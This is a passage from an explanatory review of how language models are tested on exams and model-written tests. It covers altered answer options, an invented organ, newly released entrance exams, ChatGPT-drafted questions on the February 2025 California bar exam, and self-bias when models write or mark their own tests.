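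In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) also replaced the correct option, but in a much larger experiment. They changed it to "None of the other answers" in 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from unpublished Spanish university entrance tests. They reasoned that a model cannot find this answer by association, because its wording has nothing to do with the question, so the model has to rule out every other option. The table gives accuracy for four of the models they tested, with each set of questions in its original language.

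| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private test, original | Private test, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger loss on the public questions as a sign of contamination, but the difference is small and the two sets do not cover the same subjects or levels. Memorised questions cannot be the main reason for the fall, because models also lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which they could not have memorised. GPT-3.5's score of 9% suggests another reason. It is far below what blind guessing would achieve, which means that the model avoided "None of the other answers". As the researchers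 note, exam writers often include that option but seldom make it the right one, and the model may have learned this from the exams in its training data.

The altered questions can also be flawed. Medical exams allow distractors to be partly right, so the second-best option may be a good answer once the best is removed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to 100 MedQA questions and had a clinician check each one, which left only 68 where "None of the other answers" was the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions that looked unsuitable, but their method is automatic, so some of the answers they marked wrong were probably defensible.

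On the 68 checked questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Three other models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar patterns of answers and that doctors should not let them act without supervision.

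Doctors need to notice when none of the diagnoses on a list fits the patient, and these models often did not. But neither Bedi's team nor Wen's tested doctors on the altered questions, so nobody knows how much accuracy doctors would lose. Wen and colleagues expect people to handle most of the alterations well, though they accept that a "None of the above" option can unsettle people too. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. In Bedi's experiment, the two that reason at length before answering lost the least accuracy, so current models may lose less.

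### An organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) made up an organ, the Glianorex, to see how models do on a medical exam when no real knowledge can help.

A doctor wrote a short account of the organ's discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used their own book to write four-option multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 264 questions and Claude wrote 224. The two models also translated the questions into French. The researchers then tested a range of models on the questions without showing them the textbooks.

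The models averaged 63.8%, compared with the 25% that blind guessing would give. Two doctors who had taken at least one Step of the USMLE in the previous five years tried 100 of the English questions, and each got 27% right.

To find out where the models' advantage came from, Griot and colleagues hid the question (the stem) and showed only the four options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the stem and 46.5% without it, so nearly half of its advantage over blind guessing came from the options alone. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the rest, so it was not simply choosing the longest one. In its explanations, it sometimes wrote that a specific option is more likely to be right when the others are generic. At other times it assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like a real one.

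A score of 64% on this test shows no knowledge of the Glianorex, since there is none to have. It shows how far a model can get with a feel for plausible answers, which changes the meaning of scores on similar questions. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Its score is k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If a model scores 90% and guesses blindly (g = 0.25), it knows 87% of the answers. If it guesses as well as the models did here (g = 0.64), it knows only 72%.

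On a real exam, g is probably not close to 0.64, because exam bodies edit out clues in the wording. Language models wrote these questions, and language models may be unusually good at spotting which option another model took from a textbook and which three it made up. Two doctors rated the quality of the questions at almost 7 out of 7, but nobody tried the questions on people who had studied the textbooks, so there are no statistics for identifying faulty ones. Griot and colleagues' conclusions about medical multiple-choice tests in general go further than their evidence. If experienced examiners wrote questions about the same organ, the models' score on those would show how much of the 64% is due to having language models write the questions.

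The comparison with doctors is also less striking because the doctors said the invented terms had reduced them to guessing, and their score of 27% is about what guessing yields. They may not have looked for clues in the wording. Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions. Griot and colleagues interpret this as a sign that part of the progress on medical benchmarks comes from better pattern recognition. It could equally mean that stronger models are better at most things, including guessing.

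### Testing models on new exam papers

The simplest way to rule out memorised questions is to use an exam first held after developers collected the model's training data. Yang and colleagues called for such one-time tests in 2023, and exam bodies produce them every year.

The most careful trial used South Korea's national university entrance test, the CSAT, which 554,174 people had registered to take on 13 November 2025. The people who write and review the questions spend about 40 days before the exam in a secure building, without phones or outside contact. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, started copying out the mathematics questions as soon as the exam authority released them at 2:10 p.m. Within two hours they had all 46 and had begun testing 24 models, all released before the exam.

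Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored 100 out of 100. Grok 4, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97, and gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 95.7. These scores somewhat overstate how well the models did. Models that can read images took the test under six conditions, with different combinations of text, images and language, and the GPT-5 models got perfect scores in only some of them. GPT-5 scored 82.6 with its reasoning set to the minimum.

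Guessing from the options cannot explain these results either, because 13 of the 46 questions have no options. A model with a perfect score had to solve these too, and each requires a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right one time in a thousand.

A year later, a newspaper reporter repeated the exercise with newer models. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly, 28 on English reading and 46 on mathematics. It took less than five minutes by its own estimate and used a short computer program to check two answers. The free version of Perplexity answered 71 correctly and left two questions with graphs unanswered. The free version of ChatGPT answered all the English questions correctly but only 32 of the mathematics questions, mostly because it marked 12 answers as unconfirmed.

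This was a reporter's trial, not a controlled experiment. Jung notes that the settings and the use of tools differed, so the results do not rank the three companies. The article also does not say whether the models could search the web. Using a new exam keeps its questions out of the training data, but the answers soon appear online, where a model with web access could look them up.

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, covers more subjects and includes essays. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported a trial of eight models on the June 2026 papers in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). It had two experienced teachers mark the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. In the subject combination that includes physics, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Spark X2 tied for first place with 708 points out of 750. The teachers gave the essays between 53 and 57 marks.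 They took two marks off Spark X2's solution to the last mathematics problem because it used university notation.

The newspaper did not have the official papers, so it pieced the questions together from several versions circulating online and acknowledged that they might not match the originals exactly. It could not get Guangdong's geography paper and used Shandong's instead. The total of 708 is therefore not quite a gaokao score and can be compared only approximately with the scores of Guangdong's candidates. But all the models answered the same questions, and copying errors are more likely to have lowered their scores than raised them.

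These trials and Spain's exams of January 2026, on which the best configuration scored 94.8%, show that strong models can do very well on exams they have not seen. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on new Codeforces problems in 2023 no longer indicates what current models can do.

#### How new is a new paper?

Pyeon and colleagues go too far in arguing that no model could have learned from similar problems. Exam bodies want each year's paper to resemble the last, so that marks stay comparable and teachers know what to prepare for. In the Korean mathematics exam, the type of question and the number of marks at each position have not changed since 2022. Past papers are widely available online. Narayanan and Kapoor made the related argument that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work.

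Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It did not improve on TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery puzzles. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model had become better at one benchmark but not at reasoning in general. Scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 or 11 points when near copies made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, which is the researchers' estimate of the natural rate.

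A model trained on years of past exam papers may likewise do better on a new one than its general ability would suggest, but the experiment does not establish this. It used small models and reasoning puzzles, and Olmo 3 scored so close to chance on TrueDetective that its puzzles may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. On the programming exercises, the gain for unseen problems was only seven to nine points.

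How much it matters that a model has learned from past papers depends on what its score is meant to show. Korean pupils also spend years on past papers, and this isn't considered cheating. If a model trained on old papers gets a perfect score on a new one, that is good evidence that it can solve that kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that it could handle mathematics that no examiner would set.

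An exam paper is also new to models only until developers next collect training data, and most exam bodies hold an exam once or twice a year. This is one reason Hong and colleagues plan to renew KMMLU-Pro annually. A model released in spring may have been trained on the autumn paper and thousands of worked solutions, while an older model was not, so comparing the two is unfair until the next sitting. Testers who cannot wait can keep a set of questions private, as the Spanish researchers did, or have a model write new ones from documents that appeared after the training cutoff.

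## How models write test questions and how good the questions are

A language model asked only for a hundred questions about psychology will choose the topics itself and supply every answer from memory. An exam body would choose the topics with a blueprint and have reviewers check the answers. Researchers who want model-written questions usually give the model a syllabus or a document to work from.

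### Starting from a syllabus

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) built *ConceptPsy*, a psychology test based on the requirements of China's national postgraduate entrance exam, which is also one of the exams CPsyExam draws on. They had GPT-4 write the questions, partly to avoid copyright problems and partly because they could find no multiple-choice questions on many of the topics.

Eight graduate students spent a month turning the requirements into a list of 1,383 concepts in 12 subjects. A concept is a single idea, such as the mode in statistics or random error in measurement. For each one, the students summarised a description from exam tutorials and decided whether it suited a calculation, a question about theory or a case study. Their example of random error was a marksman's trembling hand, which can send a shot off in any direction. They also wrote that random errors add up to zero over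 enough measurements, although only the average error approaches zero. GPT-4 worked from these notes, so a mistake in them could end up in an answer key.

GPT-4 wrote four questions for each concept, or about 5,500 in all. Three psychologists, who had to agree on any change, deleted questions that were poor or did not match the concept and corrected those with more than one right answer. They kept 4,573 questions, about 83%. The share ranged from 94% in the history of psychology to 70% in clinical and counselling psychology. GPT-4 may be better at writing questions about who proposed a theory than about what a counsellor should do, though the researchers do not explain the difference.

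The purpose of all this was high concept coverage, the share of a syllabus's required concepts that a set of questions tests:

concept coverage = concepts tested / concepts required

If a syllabus requires 20 concepts and a set of 60 questions tests 12 of them, the set's coverage is 12/20 = 0.6. Adding 100 questions about the same 12 concepts would not change its coverage, but adding one about a thirteenth concept would raise it to 0.65.

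CMMLU, a Chinese test modelled on MMLU, has 232 questions on professional psychology. Zhang and colleagues put the coverage of these questions at 0.59, because GPT-4 matched them to about 50 of the syllabus's 84 chapters. Sorting them by concept would have cost too much, since every prompt would have had to list all 1,383 concepts. If each question tests one concept, the 232 questions can cover at most 17% of the concepts, so the coverage figure depends on how finely the syllabus is divided.

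Another weakness is that the measurement relies on GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone checked its sorting. For seven subjects in C-Eval, where coverage averaged 0.54, GPT-4 also wrote the list of required topics. Low coverage in these subjects could mean that the questions missed important topics, or that GPT-4 listed topics the course does not require.

Low coverage is not always a fault. A 200-question exam cannot test all 1,383 concepts either, but a good blueprint makes it a fair sample of them. Gaps in coverage do more harm when a model is much better at some chapters than others. On CMMLU's psychology questions, GPT-3.5's chapter scores ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Much of this variation was luck, because the average chapter had fewer than five questions. A model with a 58% chance of getting any question right would still show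 a standard deviation of about 23 points across chapters.

ConceptPsy has around 50 questions per chapter, so its results are more convincing. Yi-34B-Chat, a Chinese model, averaged 85% on it, but its scores on its best and worst chapters differed by more than 50 points. It did well on basic concepts and badly on mathematical reasoning. A psychology test that left out statistics would not have shown this weakness.

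### Starting from a document

Many subjects have no official syllabus, and few testers can assign eight graduate students to write questions for a month. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a program that needs only a document, such as a textbook or a report, to write test questions.

The program splits the text into its sections so that the questions come from the whole document. A language model reads each section and lists topics it could write a difficult question about. For each topic, the same model goes back to the section and writes one question, its key and an explanation of why the key is right. For a multiple-choice test, it also writes the distractors. Majurski and Matuszek ask for the explanation, which test-takers never see, because it makes the model less likely to record a wrong key.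 Another model then compares the question with the section and rates how clear the question is, whether the section supports it and whether the key is correct. Majurski and Matuszek used these ratings to compare question-writing models.

One of the texts they used described French victories over the British in North America, including the defence of the fortress of Louisbourg in 1757. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B asked in which year the French navy had defended Louisbourg, and offered 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758. The generator only had to find the date in the text in front of it, whereas a model taking the test has to remember it. A generator can therefore set questions that an equally capable model, or even a better one, cannot easily answer. GPT-4's result on ConceptPsy is a milder example. It scored 84% on questions it had written itself, once it no longer had the descriptions of the concepts. (Some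 of its mistakes may be on questions whose keys the reviewers had changed.)

This advantage is largest for facts that are easy to look up but hard to remember, and it shrinks when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A generator has to solve a hard physics problem to write it, and the document helps only if it contains the solution. Majurski and Matuszek accept that their method is not yet suitable for the most capable models. The Louisbourg question also tests recall of a single fact, which Billings and colleagues advise medical exam writers to avoid.

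Writing questions from a document published after a model's training cutoff rules out memorised answers. Majurski and Matuszek tried this with a survey of research on contaminated benchmarks and with the US government's AI Action Plan. The program produced 194 questions from the survey and 235 from the plan. But a model cannot know a fact that appears only in such a document. It can only work out which answer is most plausible, as models did when they scored 64% on questions about an organ that does not exist. A tester who wants to measure knowledge needs new questions about established facts, and an ordinary textbook is a better source for those.

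An average run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $16, split evenly between creating the test and running it. That doesn't include human checking, which model-written questions need. Hong and colleagues spent about $14,000 on having people check the text of KMMLU-Pro. Majurski and Matuszek had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, write questions from free textbooks in six subjects. They read 120 of the questions and found that 111 were well formed and had a correct answer key. The other nine give an error rate of 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14%.

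One of the nine questions asked about the protective films on the Statue of Liberty's copper and on stainless steel, and about how "the text" describes them. The question was faulty because nobody could answer it fully without the textbook. Majurski and Matuszek also rejected the generator's answer for stainless steel, chromium oxide, because the textbook mentions only an oxide layer. That answer was chemically correct.

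The quality of the questions depends heavily on the model that writes them. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, possibly because they contained a lot of helpful detail. Microsoft's Phi-4 often added irrelevant material that was not in the text. GPT-4.1 wrote clear and correct questions, but they were more alike than those most other models wrote.

Majurski and Matuszek mention two related projects, YourBench, which uses documents to recreate MMLU, and AutoBencher, which searches for gaps in models' knowledge. A test made by AutoBencher's method could help a developer find weaknesses, but a model's average score on it would be a poor measure of how well the model knows the whole subject, because the topics are not a fair sample of that subject.

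### What experts and test-takers make of the questions

In the 2024 paper *QUEST-AI*, Bedi, Fleming and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample question from Step 2 of the USMLE and asked it to explain why one option was right and the others were wrong. They then asked it for a new question in the same format. They mixed 50 questions generated this way with 50 of NBME's sample questions. Three doctors and two medical students answered all 100 and guessed which ones GPT-4 had written. They guessed correctly 51.8% of the time, which is about chance.

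The three doctors then checked GPT-4's questions against reference works. Eighteen of the 50 were faulty according to at least one doctor: nine had more than one right answer, six had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no right answer. GPT-4 had still imitated the style of a licensing exam well enough to fool doctors.

The true share of faulty questions may be lower. A question failed if even one doctor objected to it, so if each doctor wrongly objected to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of sound questions would fail. The doctors were not professional exam writers. They also did not check NBME's questions in the same way, so it is unclear how many of those they would have faulted.

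Bedi and colleagues also tried to find the faulty questions automatically. They had five other models answer each question and flagged it if any of them disagreed with GPT-4's key. This caught 15 of the 18 faulty questions but also flagged 10 of the 32 sound ones. Three of the 25 remaining questions were faulty, so the error rate fell from 36% to 12%. The filter is useful for exams that people will take, but it has a serious drawback for tests of language models because it removes every question that any of the five models got wrong. All five would score 100% on the rest, and similar models would probably come close.

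GPT-4 imitated exam questions one at a time, and the resulting set did not preserve the exam's balance of topics. NBME's 50 questions included eight on social sciences, such as medical ethics, and two on the heart and circulation. GPT-4's included three on social sciences and eight on the heart and circulation. These counts are approximate, because GPT-4 sorted the questions by topic and a doctor disagreed with 8 of its 100 labels.

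Other early results were mixed. Bedi and colleagues describe a 2024 systematic review by Artsi and colleagues, *Large language models for generating medical examinations*, which found only eight studies. Artsi and colleagues concluded that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write valid questions in many branches of medicine, but that some were inaccurate or too simple. Bedi and colleagues also cite one experiment in which only 40% of the questions ChatGPT wrote for a dermatology exam were usable, and another in which human-written questions were better than model-written ones.

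A stronger model did better in 2025, but its questions still needed editing. In *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, Ito, Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 five years of past papers and the official specification. They asked it for 192 questions with nearly the same mix of subjects as the 2025 exam, leaving out questions with images and one new subject. Lecturers who regularly write mock exams rated the questions from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ready to use). The average ratings were 4.73 for coverage of the syllabus, 4.29 for difficulty, 4.18 for factual accuracy and 3.92 for wording. The accompanying explanations averaged only 3.60 for usefulness to students, but a test of language models does not need them.

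Ito and colleagues conclude that o3's questions meet national standards for factual correctness. The average hides a good deal of variation, however. The 95% margin of error on factual accuracy was 0.20, which for 192 questions implies a standard deviation of about

0.20 × √192 / 1.96 = 1.4

Because the highest possible rating was 5, an average of 4.18 with this much variation means that at least a tenth of the questions got a 1 or a 2. Each question got its rating from one lecturer, so a few strict or lenient lecturers could also have shifted the results.

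For ConceptPsy, two psychologists compared GPT-4's questions with real exam questions side by side. Across 11 subjects, they called 73% of the pairs a tie, preferred GPT-4's question in 15% and the exam question in 12%. These percentages exclude social psychology because its published figures are identical to those in another table, about how well people scored, probably because someone pasted them in by mistake. The published averages also do not match the figures for the separate subjects. The result is encouraging, but the doctors in *QUEST-AI* also found GPT-4's questions hard to tell from real ones until they looked up the answers.

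People's answers are better evidence of a question's quality than their impressions of it. A professional counsellor got 82% of a sample of 600 ConceptPsy questions right, while ten students without training in psychology averaged 25%, no better than guessing. The questions evidently require some knowledge of psychology, and their wording did not give the answers away, at least to people. In *QUEST-AI*, five people answered both NBME's questions and GPT-4's, and their scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to almost 1. The five were also three doctors and two students, whose scores would probably differ on any medical test.

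These groups are far too small to show how hard each question is (its facility) or how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones (its discrimination). California produced such figures, largely by accident, when it put model-written questions on a real exam.

### ChatGPT's questions on the California bar exam

In February 2025, 4,231 people took the California bar exam. Nobody had told them that ChatGPT had drafted 29 of its 200 multiple-choice questions.

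The State Bar, which licenses California's lawyers, had previously bought its questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). It hoped to save money by offering a remote exam, but the NCBE does not let candidates take its exam at home. In August 2024, the State Bar hired Kaplan to write new questions. It also planned to use unpublished questions from its own exam for first-year law students. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the contract with Kaplan did not specify the topics within each subject. In October, staff realised that they had no questions on several parts of criminal law, such as the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches.

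To fill the gaps, they turned to ACS Ventures, the company that analysed the exam's statistics. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025, ACS wrote prompts on the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure, but did not check whether the law was right. ACS had already used the same method to write 14 questions for a trial exam in November, and 11 of those were also used in the real exam. The admissions staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director or its board about this.

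Panels of lawyers and law teachers reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. The State Bar of California told the state's Supreme Court that at least one subject expert had also reviewed every question for legal accuracy before the exam. The California State Auditor found that a single expert had covered all seven subjects and that his main review had left out 23 questions from the November trial. Twelve days before the exam, he reviewed all 200 questions and thought six might be legally wrong. The State Bar had already printed and uploaded the questions, so it didn't change them.

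All six came from Kaplan or the first-year exam. The expert raised no legal doubts about ChatGPT's questions in the final review, but the candidates' answers revealed problems with them. ACS flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, had low or negative discrimination, or had options that hardly anyone chose. The table combines the California State Auditor's counts with average discrimination calculated from the State Bar's figures.

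| Source of questions | On the exam | Flagged | Left out of the score | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) | 0.18 |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) | 0.18 |
| ChatGPT, edited by ACS | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) | 0.13 |

The three sources look more alike in the State Bar's own averages, which include only the questions that counted towards candidates' scores. The State Bar reported an average discrimination of 0.21 for Kaplan's questions, 0.19 for the first-year exam's and 0.18 for ChatGPT's. It had already removed every question with negative discrimination, which raised ChatGPT's average more than the others.

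Six of ChatGPT's 29 questions had negative discrimination (weaker candidates did better on them than stronger ones), as did 11 of the other 171. If the source made no difference, ChatGPT would have written six or more of these 17 only about 2% of the time. On one of the six, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked correct and 50% chose another option, which suggests that the marked answer was wrong or that both answers were defensible.

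The subject does not seem to explain the difference. ChatGPT drafted 14 of the 29 criminal law questions, including all four that had negative discrimination.

ChatGPT's questions also tended to be easier. Those that counted had an average facility of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Kaplan's and 0.63 for the first-year exam's. On two of these ChatGPT questions, 96% of candidates answered correctly.

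The comparison is between professional question writing and a rushed process in which ChatGPT wrote the first draft, so it doesn't isolate what a language model can do. Kaplan's lawyers edited their questions over several rounds and revised them after the panels commented. ACS initially edited only the structure of ChatGPT's drafts, which covered topics for which nobody else had written questions. Candidates also took the exam on software that kept crashing, which makes all the statistics less reliable.

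Even this process produced some good questions. Eleven of the 29 had a discrimination of 0.20 or more, better than the average for Kaplan's. But the reviewers had trouble picking out the good questions beforehand. The panels had seen problems in only 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar eventually left out of the score. The expert gave 25 of those 29 his main review and approved all 25 after making revisions. However, ACS dropped a few of the 29 mainly to reach a planned total, and those few had acceptable statistics.

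The State Bar could have learned more from a larger trial, but it had time to try out only 35 of the 200 questions. Experts reviewed ConceptPsy's questions and the Japanese ones, but those questions had no proper trial on candidates, so they may well contain the kind of faults that the panels missed.

One critic quoted by Fortune called it "just unbelievable" that non-lawyers had used AI to draft the questions. The Auditor said that nobody had properly controlled the use of AI, but did not consider its use wrong in itself. The Auditor also criticised ACS for drafting questions, running the review panels and then analysing how its own questions performed. The State Bar lowered the pass mark because of the technical failures, not the use of ChatGPT, and this raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%.

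Since November 2025, the State Bar's staff have needed the board's approval to use AI in drafting exam questions. Other exam bodies may use AI to draft questions without announcing it. Someone who built a benchmark from the February 2025 exam and described all 200 questions as human-written would be wrong about 29 of them. Reading the questions would probably not reveal the mistake, since the doctors in *QUEST-AI* could not tell GPT-4's questions from NBME's.

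## Whether model-written tests give the same results as human-written ones

When language models take a model-written test, one of them may have written the questions, which was not true of anyone who took California's bar exam. People tend to do better on tests they write themselves, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) checked in *SILENCER* whether models do too.

### Self-bias

Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. Raw scores cannot show it, because one test may be easier than another. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They measure self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written test.

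Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 75% on a human-written test, where they average 65%. Its self-bias is

0.80/0.64 − 0.75/0.65 = 1.25 − 1.15 = 0.10

The model looks 25% better than the average on its own test but only 15% better on the other.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test, and then all seven took every test. The human-written tests for comparison were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 65%, these figures would equal about seven and four percentage points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

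Contamination distorts the figures for individual models. A model that has memorised MATH problems gets an inflated score on the human-written test, which hides its self-bias and makes the other models' self-bias look larger. A statistical check showed signs of contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The check is not fully independent of the model-written tests, because it uses each model's results on them to estimate what that model should have scored on the human-written test.

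However, the distortion cancels out in the averages. The seven models were also the reference group, so their ratios on any one test average exactly 1, even if some of them have memorised it. The figure of 0.103 means models scored about 10% above the group average on their own mathematics tests, and it would be the same if any other human-written test replaced MATH.

### Why models agree with their own wrong keys

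Yuan and colleagues looked at three possible causes. They measured the effect of style by having each model reword human-written questions. For topic, they had each model's questions reworded and answered independently. For wrong answer keys, they had each model answer human-written questions and used its answers as the key.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
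| Choice of topics | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics, that sum is 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the effects must overlap and the percentages are only approximate. The topic figures are the least certain because o3-mini, rather than human annotators, reworded and answered the many questions they required, and its mistakes and tendencies affected the result.

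Wrong answer keys matter so much because a model that makes a mistake when writing a key will often repeat it when taking the test. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and records wrong keys for 12 of them, which is about the rate that o3-mini found in these tests. If the model repeats all 12 mistakes and answers 80 of the other 88 questions correctly, it scores 92 with only 80 correct answers. Another model that also gets 80 of those 88 right, and gives the true answers to the 12 questions with wrong keys, has 92 correct answers but scores 80.

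The same thing happens when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. When wrong, the first always picks B and the second always picks C. If the first model writes the answer key and then takes the test, its answer matches the key with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The second model's answer matches that key with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first model's expected score is therefore about six times higher, even though the two models are equally accurate.

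Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let there be T models. The average score of models marked with their own keys, minus their average score when a randomly chosen model from the group writes the key, is

(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so letting models write their own keys never lowers their average score, though it can lower an individual model's score. The average stays the same only if the models all give every answer with the same probability.

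The generators in this experiment worked from a description of the task. A generator that takes its answers from a textbook should make fewer mistakes, and human reviewers can correct some of the rest. Either method should reduce self-bias, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

### Models that rank themselves first

Some tests have no keys, so a generator may also have to mark the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The table shows the average rank each model received, where 1 is best. (The averages are below 2 because of ties.)

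| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on both of the other tests. The table alone cannot show which ranking is right, because Xu and colleagues compared each model's assessment of itself with the other two models' assessments, not with human judgements.

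When a separate scoring program marked the translations, Claude's advantage on its own test fell from 0.55 to 0.09 places in the ranking, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24. Claude therefore gained mostly from marking its own work, and GPT-4.1 mostly from choosing the texts. A multiple-choice test needs no marker, but a wrong answer key has a similar effect to a biased marker.

This is weak evidence about exams in widely used languages. The models were trained on little text in languages such as Bemba, so they wrote stock phrases that were easy for them to translate. In a second experiment with ordinary chatbot prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in these languages as near zero, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it, much as it did in Bemba.

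The three models also ranked three weaker ones, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, on their answers to the Bemba prompts, and all three rankings were the same. Self-bias matters most when a model compares itself with close rivals.

### Mixing several generators

SILENCER is also the name of a method for reducing self-bias. Several generators pool their lists of topics, so that no single model determines what the test covers. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question. All the generators then answer it, and the one that wrote the original question rechecks its answer key against their answers.

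The last step combines the generators' tests. It starts by giving each generator an equal share of the combined test and calculating every model's score. It then gives a larger share to generators whose own tests produce scores similar to those on the combined test, and repeats the calculation until the shares settle. The table shows how much each stage reduced self-bias and how closely models' scores after each stage correlated with their scores on the human-written test.

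| Stage | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Shared topics, rewording and key checks | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Several generators, equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Several generators, adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Yuan and colleagues also tried a test of common sense and a second way of generating questions. Across all these trials, the full method raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, while using about 30% more computation.

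Most of the improvement came from having several models write the questions. If five models each write a fifth of a test, a model with an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions gains only about 0.02 on the whole test. That still leaves models that wrote none of the questions at a disadvantage.

Questions with low self-bias can still be flawed. As measured with o3-mini, the key checks raised the proportion of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, leaving more than one key in ten wrong. Adjusting the shares could even make some errors worse, because if most of the generators make the same mistake, the method gives more weight to those that make it.

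Rewording alone also made little difference when Zhang and colleagues tried it on ConceptPsy, the psychology test that GPT-4 wrote. After a Qwen model reworded the questions, the four models they retested scored two or three points lower and stayed in the same order. GPT-4 was not one of the four, so the trial could not show whether GPT-4 had benefited from its own style.

### How well the rankings agree

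Majurski and Matuszek compared model-written and human-written questions about the same passages of text. They combined the model-written questions from five generators into one set and gave 13 models both this set and the human-written one. The rank correlation between the models' average scores on the two sets was 0.91. When they compared accuracies on each source of passages separately, the correlation was 0.74.

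Most of the human-written questions came from datasets that test whether a program can find an answer in a text or a set of search results, and none came from licensing exams. Many, such as "What day was the game played on?", made no sense without the accompanying text, and most had no wrong options. Llama 4 Maverick reworded the questions and added three wrong options to each, so even the human-written set was partly model-written.

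Among tests written by a single model, Llama 4 Maverick's agreed best with the human-written set, with a rank correlation of 0.92 and an accuracy correlation of 0.82. Maverick also reworded the human-written questions, which may have raised its correlations, although Majurski and Matuszek report that using a different model for the rewording made little difference. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were too easy, and their accuracy correlation was only 0.28. When models had to write their answers instead of choosing from options, the rank correlation for the mixed test fell from 0.91 to 0.61.

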